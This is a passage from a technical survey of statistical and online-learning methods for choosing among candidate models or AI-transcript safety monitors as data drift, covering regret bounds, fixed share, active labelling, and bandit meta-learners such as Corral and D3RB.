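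Their analysis also covers weights that decrease gradually with age instead of a window with a fixed cutoff. The effective sample size is then 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, ignoring dependence between records. If each record in a long log gets 1% less weight than the next newer one, the effective sample size is about 199. Brock and Nagler do not say how to choose the weights from data, but they point out that any method for doing so needs extra information or an assumption about the target period, for example that recent data resemble the near future.

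### Why no method can guarantee the next period

Two monitors are enough to show why that assumption is necessary. Suppose A and B disagree on every transcript, and each has had a 50% chance of being right in every past month. Next month, the chance that A is right may change by up to V. Consider two possible futures:

- In the first, A is right with probability 50% + V and B with probability 50% − V.
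- In the second, these probabilities are the other way round.

The past records have the same distribution in both futures, so any method picks A with the same probability, q, in both. Picking the worse monitor gives an excess risk of 2V. The expected excess risk is therefore 2V(1 − q) in the first future and 2Vq in the second. These add up to 2V, so at least one is V or more.

If V is 2 percentage points, every method has an expected excess risk of at least 2 points in one of the two futures, even with a million past records. If change is unrestricted, V can be 50 points, and the worst-case guarantee is no better than tossing a coin. Capponi and colleagues prove a similar result for fitting models, where no method can avoid an excess risk of order V.

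In their theorem on adaptive windows, Han and colleagues assume that the team already has some labelled data from the period it cares about, so their guarantee covers the current month but not the next. Capponi and colleagues, who also study adaptive windows, use data only up to the previous month, and their bound includes the shift between that month and the new one. The team can't estimate that shift from data it already has. It can assume a limit on it based on past changes, or label some of the new month's transcripts before relying on its choice.

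### Sets that include the next winner most of the time

A weaker guarantee is possible without any limit on drift. In *Online Conformal Model Selection for Nonstationary Time Series*, Li and Zheng (2025) construct a *model prediction set*, a list of candidates that is updated every period. The user sets a long-run target for how often the list may leave out the next period's best model, such as 20% of the time. "Best" means the lowest measured loss in that period, not the lowest risk.

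Each period has three steps:

1. Use past losses to build a model confidence set, the kind of list described earlier for fixed conditions, at each of several confidence levels.
2. Pick the level that best balances a short list against a penalty for leaving out the best model.
3. When the new losses arrive, raise the penalty if the list left out the best model, and lower it otherwise.

If the penalty reaches a ceiling, the next list includes every candidate, so it can't miss. With the recommended settings and a 20% target, a miss raises the penalty by 16% of the ceiling and a success lowers it by 4%. Four successes offset one miss, so misses can't exceed a fifth of all periods for long. The theorem makes no assumption about how the data arise, and it implies that the miss rate over T periods exceeds the target by at most 6/T, which allows at most 206 misses in 1,000 periods.

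Li and Zheng tested the method with ten forecasting models on the daily temperature of an electricity transformer and on an index of expected stock-market volatility. The miss rate stayed close to 20% on both. The ordinary model confidence set included all ten models throughout the volatility test, so it never missed the best one but did not narrow the choice.

The new sets can also be uninformative. If ten models are equally good, luck determines which one has the lowest loss next period, so a set must contain eight of them on average to miss that model only 20% of the time. The researchers also report the smallest set from the last 20 periods, which often contained a single model, but the guarantee doesn't cover sets picked this way. Each update took about 26 seconds on a server with 128 processor cores, mostly because of the resampling in the first step.

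A long-run rate also doesn't show when the misses happen. They could all fall in the weeks after a sudden change, when a team choosing a monitor most needs the list to be right. The rate gives narrow and disastrous misses equal weight, whereas regret, which can also be bounded without assumptions about the distribution, depends on the size of each miss.

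## What can be guaranteed with no assumption about how the data arise?

A team that chooses again in every round can limit its regret on any sequence of losses, even one that an opponent designed to mislead it. With 20 monitors, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, a simple weighting rule keeps the team's expected total loss at most about 122 above the best fixed monitor's total, or about 0.012 per round.

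Theorists call this setting *prediction with expert advice*. In each round, the team assigns weights to M candidates, with the weights summing to 1. It either picks one candidate at random, using the weights as probabilities, or takes the weighted average of their forecasts. Afterwards it sees the loss of every candidate, including those it did not use. This is realistic for monitors, because all 20 can score the same transcript, and one label is enough to compute all 20 losses.

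### Exponential weights

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, adapted an older weighting rule to this setting. Their algorithm, *Hedge*, is also known as exponential weights:

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a candidate with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing the losses, multiply each candidate's weight by e^(−η × its loss).

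The learning rate η controls how strongly errors change the monitors' weights. At η = 0.049, the best value for this example, each error reduces a monitor's weight by about 5%, so a monitor with 100 more errors than another has less than 1% of the other's weight.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at M. Let L be the team's total expected loss over T rounds and L* the total loss of the best fixed candidate. Every loss is between 0 and 1.

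The final sum is at least the best candidate's own weight, e^(−ηL*). It also has an upper limit. In each round, the sum shrinks by a factor equal to the average of e^(−η × loss), using the team's probabilities. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, this average is at most e^(−η × average loss + η²/8). Over T rounds, the sum therefore falls to at most M·e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives

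**L − L\* ≤ (ln M)/η + ηT/8**

A small η makes the first term large, because the team learns slowly, and a large η makes the second term large, because the team overreacts. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln M / T), which gives

**regret ≤ √(T ln M / 2)**

The proof uses no distribution for the data, so it needs neither independence nor stationarity. The only randomness is in the team's own picks.

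The bound is no larger than the corresponding one for i.i.d. data, though it tells the team something different. If the 10,000 items were i.i.d. and the team kept the hold-out winner, the winner's expected excess risk would be at most √(ln M / (2n)), which is also 1.2 points. The 3.7-point bound calculated earlier for this case holds with 95% probability, not just on average.

### What the team gives up

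The bound applies only to the total regret over past rounds. It does not limit the loss in the next round, and most of the regret could have come from a short run of rounds.

The team also has to randomise or average. If it always ran the monitor with the highest weight, an opponent who knew this could make that monitor err in every round while the other 19 did not. The team would make 10,000 errors. At least one monitor would have run in no more than 500 rounds and so made at most 500 errors, which means the regret would be at least 9,500. Random picks prevent this, but the regret then depends partly on chance. With 95% probability, the regret of the actual picks is at most about 245, twice the bound on the expected regret.

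Averaging forecasts avoids that luck when the loss is convex, and it does much better under squared loss. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, point out that the ηT/8 term disappears for sufficiently curved losses. For squared loss and forecasts between 0 and 1, the team can then set η to 0.5, and its total regret is at most 2 ln M, or about 6 for 20 monitors, however many rounds there are.

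Rare failures are a problem for any bound on total errors. If the 10,000 transcripts include 50 cases of sabotage, a team could miss all 50 and still have regret below 122. If the loss counts only misses, the harmless transcripts leave the weights unchanged, so T is 50 and the regret bound falls to about 9 misses. The team must then leave out monitors with too many false alarms, since a monitor that always raises an alarm never misses.

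Finally, the comparator is one fixed candidate, which may have become poor. Suppose each round is a batch of transcripts and the loss is the error rate on that batch. Monitor A has an error rate of 5% for 5,000 rounds and then 25% for the next 5,000, and Monitor B has the same rates in the opposite order. Each has a total loss of 1,500, while switching from A to B halfway would give 500.

Hedge, tuned for two monitors and 10,000 rounds, also ends with a loss of about 1,500. After 5,000 rounds, it has given A nearly all the weight, and B catches up so slowly that it still has less than 1% of the weight after 9,000 rounds. The regret is close to zero, but the team has used the wrong monitor for almost half the rounds.

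### Fixed share

The *fixed share* algorithm corrects this by keeping every candidate's probability from getting too close to zero. After each Hedge update, the team takes a small fraction α of the total probability and divides it equally among all M candidates. A monitor that did badly for months can then regain probability quickly if it starts doing well.

In the two-monitor example, the best settings for one switch are α = 0.0001 and η = 0.096. With them, B overtakes A within roughly 300 rounds of the change, and the total loss is about 570 instead of 1,500.

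The comparator can now be any sequence of candidates that switches at most K times. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a general bound that, in this case, becomes

**regret ≤ (1/η) × [ln M + K ln(M/α) + (T − 1 − K) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηT/8**

For 20 monitors, 10,000 rounds and K = 5, the best α is 0.0005 and the expression in square brackets is about 61. With the best η, the regret is at most 552, or 5.5 points per round. This bound is 4.5 times the one for Hedge, but the comparator is much stronger.

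Hedge could instead treat every possible sequence with five switches as a separate candidate. There are about 4 × 10²⁵ such sequences, and the resulting bound would be 543. Fixed share has a bound within 2% of that while storing only 20 weights.

The best settings depend on K, which the team doesn't know in advance. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) shows that a sharing rate of 1/t in round t works almost as well as the best fixed rate, whatever K is. Under squared loss with K = 5, the bound on total regret is about 146, compared with 122 for the best fixed rate. But for 0-1 loss, the best learning rate still depends on K.

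*Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed share to pick training examples for language models. The candidates are scoring rules that predict which examples will be most useful. The most useful examples change as the model learns, so ordinary weights would settle on a rule that worked early in training and be unable to shift to a better one later.

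Wang and colleagues' method outperformed earlier ones on three datasets, but the regret bound explains little of that success because it measures how well the rules rank the examples in each batch, not how good the trained model is. They also chose the learning and sharing rates by trying a small grid of values, because the values in the theorem require knowing K.

### Regret over every interval

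A team may care more about avoiding long stretches of poor performance than about the number of switches. *Interval regret*, also called adaptive regret, compares the team's choices with the best fixed candidate for each stretch of consecutive rounds up to a given length.

Fixed share limits this too. At the start of any stretch, every candidate has probability at least α/M, so earlier rounds can't have put any of them too far behind. For 20 monitors and stretches of up to 1,000 rounds, the bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues is about 74, or 0.074 per round over a full 1,000.

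The guarantee is much weaker over short stretches. When a method is tuned for stretches of 100 rounds, the bound is about 21 in total, or 21 percentage points per round, so a team that sees one batch a day would have little protection over three months. Each tuning also suits only one stretch length, though Orabona covers *strongly adaptive* algorithms, which handle all lengths at once. None of these methods needs an estimate of how fast conditions are changing, unlike the adaptive windows for drifting data.

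### From a stream to one checkpoint

Regret bounds suit a team that can change its choice every round. A team that must deploy one checkpoint needs a bound on that checkpoint's risk. A method called *online-to-batch conversion* can provide such a bound from the training run itself.

Suppose a team trains a learner on a stream of examples, using each example only once. Before training on an example, the team tests the current checkpoint on it and records the loss. After n examples, the team has tested n checkpoints, each on one example that it had not seen. The average of these n losses is the *online loss*.

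The checkpoints depend on the data, so the basic hold-out proof doesn't apply. *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, 2004) uses a *martingale* argument instead of relying on independence. A martingale is a running total whose next change is zero on average, whatever has happened so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

The current checkpoint depends only on earlier examples. If the data are i.i.d., the next example is a fresh draw, so the checkpoint's expected loss on it equals its risk. The running total of (risk − loss) is therefore a martingale, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it can drift from zero. With probability at least 1 − δ,

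**average risk of the n checkpoints ≤ online loss + √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)**

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.4 points. The bound holds for any learner, including a neural network, because the team measures the online loss rather than predicting it from theory. If the learner also has low regret, its online loss is close to that of the best fixed predictor, so its average risk is close to the oracle's. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) gives a general version of this result.

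At least one checkpoint must be as good as the average, but the team still has to find it. When the loss is convex, it can average the checkpoints' predictions instead. For 0-1 loss it can pick a checkpoint at random, which gives the average risk in expectation, or use a selection rule from an earlier conference version of the 2004 paper. The rule scores each checkpoint on all the examples that came after it, adds a penalty that is larger when there are fewer of them, and picks the lowest total. The guarantee is then

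**risk of the chosen checkpoint ≤ online loss + 6·√(ln(2(n + 1)/δ) / n)**

The last term is about 22 points for 10,000 examples and 2.5 points for a million.

The penalty favours early checkpoints. With 10,000 examples, a checkpoint saved after 7,000 has 3,000 left for scoring and a penalty of about 6 points. One saved after 9,500 has a penalty of about 15 points, so the rule picks it over the earlier one only if its measured error is at least about 9 points lower. The final checkpoint has no examples left, so the rule can never choose it. This is a drawback because the last checkpoint did about as well as a carefully selected one in the fine-tuning runs described earlier.

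Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*, obtained better bounds for learners that make few errors. If the online loss is 1% after 100,000 examples, their bound puts the average risk within 0.56 percentage points of it, compared with 0.77 for the original bound. But with 10,000 examples, their bound is worse than the original because of its constants.

This conversion requires the i.i.d. assumption again because risk concerns future data. If the stream drifts, the online loss still correctly records past performance, but it no longer estimates any checkpoint's risk on future tasks.

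The selection rule can be extended to handle some dependence between examples. *Three rates of convergence or separation via U-statistics in a dependent framework* (2021) extends it to a type of Markov chain, in which each example depends on the past only through the one before it. The method leaves a gap between the data used to train a checkpoint and the data used to score it, for much the same reason that blocking leaves gaps in a log. Training on the same examples several times is a different problem, because after the first pass the learner has already seen the examples the team tests it on.

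### When labels are costly

Hedge needs a label in every round, which is a lot of work if a person has to read each transcript. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (Karimi, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) presents a version that collects a label mainly when it would help to distinguish between the candidates.

For each possible label, the team adds up the probabilities of the candidates that would be wrong to get a total r, then computes r(1 − r). The largest result is the probability of asking for the label. If monitors with 60% of the probability predict sabotage and the others do not, this is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. If all the monitors agree, the team doesn't ask. Otherwise, the probability of asking is kept above a small minimum, which decreases over time, so that the team sometimes checks cases where nearly all the probability is on one prediction.

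When the team does get a label, it divides each loss by the probability of having asked. An error on a case with a 24% chance therefore counts about 4.2 times, which makes up for similar cases that nobody labelled. Karimi and colleagues proved that on any sequence fixed in advance,

**expected regret ≤ 2·√(2T ln M)**

For 20 monitors and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 490, four times the bound for Hedge with every label. Labelling a random quarter of the cases gives the same bound, but the adaptive rule often needs fewer labels. If at least two monitors disagree in every round and the best monitor errs 500 times, the expected number of labels is at most about 1,900.

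The number can be much higher if every candidate is poor. The rule also never selects cases for labeling when all the monitors agree on them. Skipping these cases doesn't affect the regret, but the labels then leave out any sabotage that every monitor misses, so the team can't use them to estimate a miss rate.

For i.i.d. streams, Karimi and colleagues also bound the probability of picking the wrong candidate at the end, but the bound is very loose when the top candidates are close. If the best of 20 monitors is 2 points better than the runner-up and the two differ on 10% of cases, the bound falls below 5% only after about 23 million rounds.

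*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models that write free text. Free text has no fixed list of possible labels, so the method, Online LLM Picker, treats each model's answer as if it were the correct one, measures how much the other answers differ from it, and computes the variance of the resulting losses across models. It then multiplies the largest variance by a measure of how evenly the current weights are spread across models, so it asks for fewer reference answers once one model is clearly ahead.

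No theorem bounds the regret of this version. The earlier proof doesn't apply because it requires the probability of asking to be at least as large as the variance, and the new factor can make that probability smaller than the variance. The correct answer may also differ from everything the models wrote.

Turrin and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with 5 to 54 models each, averaging over 500 random streams per dataset. The loss was 1 minus the similarity between a model's answer and a reference answer. The table compares the method's regret with that of the best of four simpler labelling rules, which used the same number of labels on average.

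| Dataset | Labels / prompts | Regret, best simpler rule | Regret, Online LLM Picker | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 / 700 | 9.22 | 3.67 | 2.51× |
| SQuAD (reading questions) | 450 / 5,000 | 21.67 | 8.78 | 2.47× |
| SQuAD v2 (some unanswerable) | 800 / 5,000 | 14.58 | 5.98 | 2.44× |
| FinQA (financial questions) | 200 / 500 | 6.10 | 3.10 | 1.97× |
| Calculus | 65 / 500 | 1.58 | 0.82 | 1.93× |
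| Long-form answers, canonical | 300 / 600 | 8.53 | 5.39 | 1.58× |
| MedCalc (medical calculations) | 400 / 750 | 7.03 | 4.57 | 1.54× |
| MT-Bench (conversations) | 50 / 78 | 2.06 | 1.72 | 1.19× |
| Long-form answers, prompt | 450 / 850 | 9.88 | 8.45 | 1.17× |
| Grammar correction | 1,200 / 2,000 | 2.27 | 2.25 | 1.01× |

The regret fell by a factor of at least 1.9 on the five datasets where the method labelled at most 40% of the prompts, and by a factor of less than 1.6 where it labelled half or more. The researchers set each budget high enough for their method to identify the best model with high confidence, so choosing which prompts to label probably helped least on datasets whose models are hard to tell apart.

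The absolute gains were small. On SQuAD, the regret per prompt fell from 0.43 to 0.18 points of similarity, so even the simpler rule was close to the best model on average.

How many labels the method saves also depends on how close to the best model the team needs to be. To get within 0.1% of the best score on every stream, the method needed fewer labels than the best simpler rule on all ten datasets, by up to 71%. To get within 2.5%, it needed 15% to 35% fewer labels on five datasets, the same number on three, and 20% and 28% more on the other two. A team that would accept any near-best model therefore has less reason to use it. If all the prompts are available at the start, the team can instead compare them before choosing which to label, as in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026).

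Turrin and colleagues recommend their method for deployments where the data shift, but they drew every test stream i.i.d. from a fixed dataset. Their experiments therefore don't show how quickly the method would detect that a different model had become the best. The method also has no sharing step like the one that lets fixed share recover from such a change.

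## What if the candidates keep learning while they are compared?

The monitors in the previous section did not change, and each one scored every transcript. Now suppose the team runs several coding agents that can learn. Each task goes to one agent, and only that agent sees the result and improves. If the team judges the agents by their early results, it may abandon the one that would have become the best. Some methods provably limit the resulting loss, but the limit is much higher than for fixed candidates, and part of the increase is unavoidable.

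Each agent here is a *base learner*, and the procedure that decides which one to use in each round is the *meta-learner*. The meta-learner gets *bandit feedback*, which is the loss of only the base learner it used. Exponential weights needs every base learner's loss in every round, so the meta-learner can't run it directly.

### A slow learner that ends up ahead

Suppose learner A has an error rate of 0.05 + 1/√k after k uses, capped at 1, while learner B always has an error rate of 0.10. After 100 trials each, A fails 15% of tasks and B fails 10%, so B looks better. A catches up after 400 uses, and after 10,000 it fails 6% of tasks, 4 percentage points fewer than B.

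The table shows how many errors the team should expect over 10,000 tasks.

| Strategy | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| Use A throughout | 700 |
| Alternate between A and B | 890 |
| Use B throughout | 1,000 |
| Try each 100 times, then keep B | 1,014 |

A larger trial of the same kind would not help until each learner had more than 400 uses. Even then, A's average over the whole trial would look worse than B's until about 1,540 uses, because it includes A's early errors.

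*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) explains why an ordinary regret bound gives no protection here. Such a bound compares the meta-learner with each base learner as that base learner actually performed. If the team has used A only 100 times, the bound compares the meta-learner with an A that still fails 15% of tasks, so choosing B looks right. The team needs a comparison with A as it would have performed if it had handled every task.

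*Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) reports this failure on three simulated control tasks. The base learners were five copies of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with step sizes from 0.01 to 0.000001. One meta-learner, UCB, was a bandit method that picks the option with the highest plausible average reward. It led the other meta-learners early in training, then levelled off. It had committed to a step size that worked well at first and did not switch when others became better.

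In the guarantees below, a learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best possible decision rule. If that rule fails on 5% of tasks, A's regret after k uses is about 2√k and B's is 0.05k. A's regret is larger at first, but B's eventually exceeds it.

### Corral

Agarwal and colleagues proved that no meta-learner can succeed with arbitrary base learners. In their counterexample, one of two base learners has constant regret when it runs alone, yet every meta-learner's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. A learner can behave very differently when it doesn't control every decision, so a guarantee requires more than assuming that a base learner performs well when it runs alone.

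Their method, *Corral*, picks one learner at random in each round and gives all of them *importance-weighted* feedback. The picked learner receives its loss divided by the probability that it was picked, and the others receive a loss of zero. As in the label-saving method described earlier, the division makes the feedback correct on average. However, a learner with a 1% chance of being picked receives zero in about 99% of rounds and 100 times its actual loss in the rest.

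Each base learner must therefore meet a *stability* condition. Let ρ be the largest value of 1/p during the run. A learner is stable with exponent α if this feedback multiplies its regret bound by at most ρ^α, on average. Agarwal and colleagues show that many standard bandit algorithms meet the condition with α at most ½, though some need small changes first.

Learner A shows why an exponent of ½ is natural. If A handles only a share p of the tasks, its error rate after t rounds is about 0.05 + 1/√(pt), so its regret is 1/√p times as large as if it handled them all. At p = 1%, that is ten times as large, and A needs about 40,000 rounds to get the 400 uses that bring it level with B.

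A meta-learner must therefore avoid giving a slow starter too small a probability. EXP3, which uses exponential weights with importance-weighted losses, fails to do this. Suppose A's estimated total loss is 1,000 higher than B's and the learning rate is 0.01. EXP3 then picks A about once in 22,000 rounds. In Corral, the inverse of a learner's probability grows only in proportion to the difference in losses, so with the same numbers Corral would still pick A 9% of the time. Corral also keeps a separate learning rate for each learner and raises it when that learner's probability falls past certain thresholds, so that it can respond faster if the learner improves.

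For base learners with α = 1, Corral's expected regret is, ignoring logarithms, of order

**√(MT) + M × (regret of the base learner when run alone)**

for M learners and T rounds. With A and B and a million tasks, setting the constants to one, this is about 5,400, compared with about 2,000 for A alone.

The bound holds only if the team sets Corral's learning rate using the regret of the learner it wants to match, which it usually doesn't know. For a learner with α = ½ and regret d√T, a default learning rate of 1/√T gives a bound of order (M + d²)√T. If the team knew d, it could get a bound of order d√(MT) instead. With two learners and d = 10, these are about 102√T and 14√T.

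### Regret balancing

Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, replace random picks with a rule that is easier to follow. Each base learner comes with a *candidate regret bound*, a claim about how large its regret can be after n uses. The claim may be false. In each round, the meta-learner does the following:

1. Use the remaining learner whose claimed regret so far is lowest.
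2. Pass the result to that learner only.
3. Eliminate any learner whose claim the results contradict.

The rule keeps the claimed regrets nearly equal. If all the claims are true, the total regret is at most about M times the lowest claimed regret. A learner that is claimed to learn quickly gets used more often, but it also needs better results to avoid elimination.

For example, suppose A and B both claim a regret of at most 2√n. The claim is true for A but false for B after 1,600 uses. After 40,000 uses each, the claim allows an average regret of 1 percentage point. B has failed 10% of its tasks, so if its claim were true, the best possible error rate would be at least 9%, or 7.9% after allowing 1.1 points for sampling error. But A has failed only 6% of its tasks, so the best possible rate is at most 7.1% with the same allowance. These bounds contradict each other, so B's claim must be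 false, and the meta-learner eliminates B.

The test doesn't require B to be worse than A from the start, and with high probability it never eliminates a learner whose claim is true. A learner with a false claim can survive for a long time if it performs well enough.

When the claims have the form d√n, the total regret is, ignoring constants and logarithms, at most

**(M + d√F) × d√T**

where d belongs to the best learner with a true claim and F is the number of false claims. With 20 learners, 16 false claims and d = 2, the bound is 28 times the best true claim. If the learners with false claims do badly enough that their regret grows in proportion to their uses, the factor approaches M in the long run, because the meta-learner soon eliminates them.

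This method does not need Corral's stability condition, but someone has to supply the claims. Theoretical regret bounds are typically far larger than learners' actual regret, and an overly optimistic claim can get a good learner eliminated. The team could enter several copies of each learner with different claims, but that increases M and splits the training data among them.

### Estimating regret from the data

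*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2024) removes the need for claims. Its method, *D3RB*, estimates each learner's *regret coefficient*, which is the learner's regret divided by the square root of its number of uses, or a fixed minimum if that is larger. A's coefficient stays close to 2. B's is 0.5 after 100 uses, 2 after 1,600 and 5 after 10,000.

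D3RB starts every estimate at the minimum, usually 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Use the learner with the lowest value of (estimated coefficient) × √(number of uses).
2. Pass the result to that learner only.
3. Compare its average result with the best average of any learner. If the gap is too large for its estimated coefficient, after allowing for sampling error, double the estimate.

Doubling a learner's estimate cuts its share of tasks to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but never to zero. If D3RB were given the true regrets of A and B, it would assign A about 67% of the first 10,000 tasks and make about 830 errors. Over a million tasks, A's share would rise to 96%.

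In practice, D3RB first has to detect the difference. With the allowances for sampling error in the paper's proof, it would alternate between A and B until it had used each about 22,000 times, then double its estimate for B. A would already be the better learner for most of that time.

With probability at least 1 − δ, D3RB's regret is, ignoring logarithms, at most of order

**dM√T + d²√(MT)**

Here d is the minimum, across learners, of each learner's highest coefficient so far. For A and B, with the constants set to one, the bound is about 970 after 10,000 tasks. Always using B gives a regret of only 500, so the guarantee isn't useful at that scale. After a million tasks the bound is about 9,700, compared with a regret of 50,000 for B and 2,000 for A.

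A variant called *ED2RB* estimates the coefficients directly from the gaps between learners, so its estimates can fall as well as rise. Its bound is never worse and can be better for a learner that improves after a slow start.

The experiments compared both methods with others on six simulated bandit problems. The base learners were either identical copies or differed in how much they explored or how many input features they used. The table shows total regret, averaged over 100 runs.

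| Problem and differences between learners | D3RB | ED2RB | Corral | Grid of claimed bounds | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five actions, identical copies | 431 | 560 | 5,498 | 6,452 | 574 |
| Five actions, exploration | 1,608 | 1,413 | 2,807 | 3,452 | 918 |
| Linear rewards, exploration | 1,150 | 1,135 | 2,605 | 3,169 | 3,052 |
| Linear rewards with context, exploration | 411 | 406 | 1,632 | 1,073 | 1,644 |
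| Linear rewards, features | 1,733 | 1,556 | 3,166 | 4,223 | 3,932 |
| Linear rewards with context, features | 2,347 | 2,365 | 5,294 | 6,258 | 5,718 |

UCB performed best on the second problem despite having no guarantee in this setting, and its deficit on the first is within the uncertainty. On the other four, D3RB and ED2RB each had at most 55% of the regret of any other method shown. These problems are small and stationary, so they test the theory more than its use in training large models.

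### Training neural networks with D3RB

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) used D3RB in *ORSO* to choose among reward functions while training simulated robots. The method found rewards about as good as those designed by experts, with up to eight times less compute. They also proved that a slow start does no lasting harm if one learner's average keeps improving and its total reward is never below any other learner's after the same number of uses. Learner A does not meet this condition, because its total is worse than B's for the first 1,540 uses.

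Afshar and Pacchiano then tested D3RB on four Atari games, with three neural-network designs as base learners. Separate training runs had shown which design was best. The table shows each design's share of the training rounds.

| Game | Best design | Middling design | Worst design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| Asterix | 46% | 29% | 25% |
| Pong | 58% | 21% | 21% |

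D3RB's final performance was comparable to that of the best design trained alone, averaged over three random seeds. But its advantage over an equal split was modest in some games. In Breakout, the best design got 43% of the rounds instead of a third, and the worst still got 28%.

According to the paper's analysis, a learner's share of the rounds is inversely proportional to the square of its regret coefficient. The Pong shares would then mean that the best design's coefficient was only about 40% lower than the others'. D3RB concentrates training on one learner only when the others are much worse.

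In the step-size experiments where UCB committed too early, D3RB and ED2RB outperformed the four other meta-learners, including Corral and EXP3. However, they are poorly suited to long lists of learners because the main term of their bound is proportional to the number of learners, M. The bound for exponential weights with full feedback is proportional to √(ln M). Going from 2 learners to 20 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by about 2.1.

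### Doing better than every learner's average

Reinforcement-learning runs with identical settings can end very differently. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of finding a good strategy that fails 10% of tasks, and otherwise gets stuck with one that fails 20%. A single run then fails 15% of tasks on average. If a meta-learner starts five runs with independent random seeds, the chance that all of them get stuck is about 3%. Once it has identified the best of the five, its long-run failure rate averages about 10.3%, though the search itself adds errors.

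D3RB's guarantee covers this case because it uses each learner's actual regret in the run. Corral's bound uses each learner's expected regret, so it doesn't tighten when a learner happens to do better than expected. This helps explain why D3RB had less than a tenth of Corral's regret in the simulations with identical copies.

A lucky run here is one that has found a better strategy, not one that scored high on a few easy tasks, which would be another case of the winner's curse. The regret in D3RB's bound depends on each strategy's expected reward, and the test allows for noise in the observed rewards.

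Afshar and Pacchiano give a formula for the number of copies. If each copy fails to meet the desired regret bound with probability γ, the team needs about ln(δ)/ln(γ) copies, rounded up, to bring the probability that they all fail down to δ. For δ = 0.05, that means two copies if γ = 0.2 and five if γ = 0.5. The calculation requires the failures to be independent, so running more seeds will not help if all the copies share a flawed reward function.

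### A price that no method can avoid

*The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (Marinov and Zimmert, 2021) showed that the factor of d² in several of these bounds is not a weakness of the proofs. The paper studied problems in which a decision-maker sees some information, called the context, then picks one of K actions and sees only that action's loss. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each context.

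Suppose one base learner searches a small class of policies and another searches a much larger class that includes the small one. If the decision-maker knows which class to use, the best regret for a class of N policies is of order √(KT ln N). Ideally, a meta-learner would achieve this rate for the smallest class containing the best policy, without knowing in advance which class that is. This is possible with full feedback, but Marinov and Zimmert proved that it is impossible with bandit feedback, even if the data are i.i.d.

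Their lower bound describes a trade-off. If a method guarantees regret of order c√T for the small class, there is a problem on which its regret for the large class is at least of order

**max(c, (ln N)/c) × √T**

The table uses a million rounds and a large class with ln N = 100, with the constants set to one.

| Guarantee for the small class | Best possible guarantee for the large class |
|---|---|
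| 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | about 33,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 |

A decision-maker who knew the right class could have regret of 1,000 for the small class or 10,000 for the large one, but no single method can guarantee both. The best available compromises form a *Pareto frontier*, where improving one guarantee makes the other worse. Marinov and Zimmert also gave a method that reaches this frontier, up to factors that depend on the numbers of actions and classes. If the large class has its usual coefficient d = √(ln N) and c is 1, the lower bound is d²√T, which is where the square comes from.

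The proof uses a problem with one safe action and two informative ones. The safe action has a slightly lower loss than an informative action chosen at random, but it gives no information. The large class contains many policies for choosing between the informative actions, and one of them may be better than the safe action. Each test of an informative action adds the same small expected loss, and detecting that a good policy exists takes about as many tests as identifying it. A method that tests rarely, to protect its guarantee for the small class, will therefore miss the good policy when there is one.

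For i.i.d. data, this exact trade-off applies to methods that choose a policy before seeing the context. A separate theorem covers every method but rules out only the ideal rates and a weaker family of rates that earlier researchers had hoped for.

Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Pareto Optimal Model Selection in Linear Bandits*, found a similar limit when the reward is a linear function of an unknown number of features, even if the available actions never change. Their lower bound includes a factor of 1/1,024, so it is more useful for showing how regret must grow than for estimating its size in a particular deployment. They also showed that a variant of Corral can reach this limit with a suitable learning rate.

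These are worst-case results. A meta-learner can do better when the wrong learners are clearly bad, as in the elimination method. It can also avoid the problem if the team can show every task to every learner, which turns bandit feedback into full feedback. For coding agents, this would mean running all M agents on every task, which takes M times as many runs.

### Using prior knowledge

Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Bayesian Online Model Selection*, obtain a bound without the square by assuming that the meta-learner knows a *prior*, the probability distribution from which its environment was drawn. The method, B-MS, updates these probabilities after each result. In each round it then does the following:

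1. Draw one plausible set of average rewards for all the actions from the updated probabilities.
2. Calculate what each base learner's regret so far would be if those rewards were correct.
3. Use the learner with the lowest calculated regret.

A learner that has been used only a few times has had little chance to build up regret, so the method keeps returning to it. All the learners' results update the same probabilities, although each learner trains only on its own results.

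Ignoring logarithms, the expected regret is at most of order

**dM√T + √(MT)**

With two learners and d = 10, this bound is about 21√T, compared with 161√T for D3RB. The bound for B-MS is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so regret in an unlikely environment could be much higher. It therefore does not contradict the lower bound of Marinov and Zimmert, which concerns the worst environment. Nobody has yet proved how low the average regret can be.

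The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the prior is correct, and that the environment stays fixed after the initial draw. The main experiments used normally distributed rewards, which can fall outside that range, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. In those experiments, B-MS performed about as well as the best of six learners with different amounts of exploration.

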